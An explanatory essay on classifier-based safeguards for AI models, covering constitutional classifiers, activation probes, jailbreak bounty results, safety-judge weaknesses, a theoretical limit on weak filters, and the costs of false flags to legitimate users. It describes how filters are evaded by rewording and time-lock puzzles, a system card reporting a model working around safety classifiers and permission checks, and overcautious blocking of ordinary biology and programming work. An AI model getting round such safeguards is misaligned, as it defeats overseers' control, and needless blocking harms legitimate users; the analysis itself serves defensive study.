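An output filter can judge a text by its meaning, which a paraphrase preserves, but because it is a trained classifier, it may learn to rely on wording instead. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, with cyberattacks.

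A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A non-expert trying to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, because a method that works at one step then works at the others.

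### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and what it should block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Training data comes from these rules:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the allowed and the forbidden categories.
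2. The same model answers them, which gives harmless and harmful examples with known labels.
3. Automatic tools reword the examples, translate them and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The labels stay the same.
4. Another model, given descriptions of known attacks, invents new ones for the training set.

The third step is meant to teach the filter to judge content rather than wording. If the same forbidden question appears in many wordings and several languages, memorising any one version helps the filter little. This is adversarial training with rewrites generated by a language model, similar to Unit 42's work with phishing scripts. Anthropic also rewrites harmless examples, which should stop the filter from treating a translation as suspicious in itself. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, adding more kinds of rewriting generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed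 false positive rate. More training data and larger filters also helped.

The 2025 system has one filter that reads the user's request and another that reads the response as the model writes it. After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful, and it stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to stop a response, longer responses give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each of 500 tokens had an independent one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly stop 0.5% of such responses. The real figure would be lower because estimates for neighbouring tokens are closely related, but the designers still have to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate for whole responses.

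### The 2025 tests

The best-known results of this work come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside attackers, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

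However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Such a high refusal rate also makes it much easier to stop attackers.

Anthropic then built a cheaper system for chemical weapons only and tested it automatically. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, the guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without the filters. With the filters, the model refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

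These are good results, but nobody spent thousands of hours attacking this second system. The 0.38% figure and the prototype's record against human attackers come from different systems, so together they don't show that any single filter was both usable and able to withstand such attacks.

Grading was also a problem because a program scored each answer against a list of expected details, and many of the highest scores came from exploiting that list. Some participants had reworded a question so much that it was no longer clearly harmful. In the terms used for Android malware, these rewrites failed to preserve semantics. Sharma and colleagues think many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

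One participant's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had correctly flagged a response.

### Reading the model's internal state

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the 2025 design in stages. They first had one filter read each response together with the request, because some responses can be understood only in context. This took 50% more compute. They then put a filter that uses less compute in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the better one. In the final version, the front filter is a probe.

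A probe uses the guarded model's activations, which are lists of numbers the model already calculates at each token to represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, as DREBIN does with an app's features. Averaging the score over several tokens keeps a single odd word from causing a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate filter would need about 8 billion.

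The probe may also be harder to fool by rewording. An attacker can choose words that a separate filter misclassifies, but the guarded model has to process the request correctly to give a useful answer, and the probe uses the result of that processing. The experiments give this some support. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's than two separate filters' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with one separate filter worked better than combining two separate filters. Malware defenders benefit from combining different kinds of evidence for the same reason.

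The table compares the stages. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and response read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
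| Cheap filter added in front | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. Out of a million ordinary exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500.

If the 2025 design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add roughly 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

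The gain in robustness is uncertain because it is estimated from one vulnerability. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Attackers also differ in skill. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the version in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

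### Safety judges and style

Researchers often use a language model as a safety judge to decide whether another model's answer is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested whether an answer's style affects the verdict. Another language model rewrote the answers as bullet points, news or stories, which barely changed human judgments.

Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy, and news style had mixed effects. Story style made some judges pass more unsafe answers. It had a smaller, opposite effect on LLaMA Guard, an output filter from Meta. LLaMA Guard's false positive rate, the share of harmless answers it wrongly blocks, rose by 6 percentage points. Because story style shifted judges in different directions, no single correction would work for all of them.

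*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes in style can greatly increase the share of harmful answers that judges miss. It also raises a problem with tests that generate many candidate answers and count the attack as successful if the judge calls any of them harmful. If a judge wrongly calls 2% of harmless answers harmful, an attack that produced 50 independent harmless answers would still count as a success 64% of the time. Published success rates can therefore be too low or too high.

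Anthropic addresses this weakness by training on paraphrased and translated versions of examples and giving every version the same label. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of rewriting helped, which suggests that the approach works, but they measured this on jailbreak attempts and not on plain changes of style.

### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models have harmful prompts that no prompt filter can recognise if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a known amount of computation, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't.

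For any such filter, these prompts are practically indistinguishable from innocent ones, which means

Pr[flagged | harmful] ≈ Pr[flagged | innocent].

A filter that flags 0.05% of innocent prompts would catch only about 0.05% of these harmful ones. More training wouldn't help.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is plausible but unproven, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for a malicious one to go unnoticed among them. Its assumption about speed is realistic, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would defeat much of the purpose. The weak point is the model, which Ball and colleagues construct for the proof and accept is contrived in its behaviour. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, as when an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning,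 but people are more likely to remember theoretical weaknesses that became real than those that didn't.

Two further results cover more powerful filters. Even a filter with much more time can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and a related problem involved no secret arrangement with an attacker, and together made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

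The result for output filters applies when judging harm is itself very hard. It is more relevant to a business plan with a subtle harmful effect than to weapon instructions that an expert would recognise at once.

Ball and colleagues also consider a filter that rewords each prompt before the model reads it. They show that if a watermark can survive a given kind of editing, then a harmful prompt can survive a filter that edits in the same way. Progress on robust watermarks would therefore weaken the case for this defence.

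They conclude that judgment has to be part of the model. Sharma and colleagues' measurements are evidence against this for 2025 models. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, safety training reduced the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The theorem doesn't cover a probe, which reads the model's internals after the model has done the heavy computation. It also doesn't determine how often a filter fails on the prompts people actually send.

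### Sending requests to a weaker model

A filter can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice. Vetted organisations can use the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some filters removed.

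This changes where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of letting a harmful one through and *F* the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing something harmful is 10,000 times as bad as flagging something harmless, the filter should flag anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If flagged requests go to a weaker model instead, and this is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, which justifies more false flags. Anthropic calls the range of probably harmless requests that are blocked a "safety margin", and it made Fable 5's wider than any before.

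The argument works only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. This seems to hold for cyberattacks. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its filters performed about as well as Opus 4.8, so an attacker would gain little by using it instead of Opus 4.8.

At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch. Almost all of these sessions must have been innocent unless misuse is very common. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, and the filters flagged 95% of malicious sessions and 5% of the rest, only about one flagged session in 500 would be malicious.

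### What legitimate users lose

These false flags mostly affect people who work in the guarded fields. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the constitution, generating new training data and retraining the filter cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in testing that August. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the other model, Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

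Cybersecurity filters improved too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the September version interrupts programmers about 60% less often per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure accuracy alone.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* illustrates the lost performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 fell from 93% to 56%. A drop that large suggests that blocked questions were counted as wrong, because a capable substitute should have answered many of them correctly.

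Users also have less control than the notice implies. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters read files and search results as well as messages, so something a user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user changes it back. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, and innocent users whose requests fall into those categories pay too.

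A hidden limit is worse, because the user can't tell a weak answer from a restricted one. Fable 5 launched with undisclosed limits on requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. It warned that false positives might increase as it refined the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicts that Anthropic will reduce false flags but keep its generally aggressive approach.

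### What the provider can see and change

Every query to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so a search for a jailbreak leaves a record of failed attempts, and the provider can slow down or close the account. Repeated flags are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. If each ordinary request had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a person who sent 100 requests would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting three or more flags. In practice, flags cluster, because an expert such as a toxicologist asks similar questions that may all be flagged for the same reason. Banning accounts based on the number of flags would remove many experts along with the attackers, so a provider needs to look at what the flagged requests have in common.

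Reward programmes invite participants to keep trying after each block, so in this respect they probably understate how hard a real attack is. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts across many accounts. Anthropic says companies copying its models have used thousands of fake accounts.

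Finding an attack spread over many requests requires stored data, so Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously avoid storage. It relaxed this policy in September, letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention while it prepared a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud servers. The filters still check each request as it arrives, but a provider without stored records has more trouble linking attempts made on different days.

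Providers can also replace a filter for everyone at once. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained filter blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new filter also flagged more routine programming than the old one. Like the malware classifiers trained on known attacks, it addresses one weakness, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how well it would block a different technique.

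Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without a filter or a probe, and the developer can't see their requests, close their accounts or install an update. Safety training stays in the weights, but users can weaken it by training the model further.

Unfiltered models also limit what a filter on a stronger model can prevent. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. One proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools already allow.
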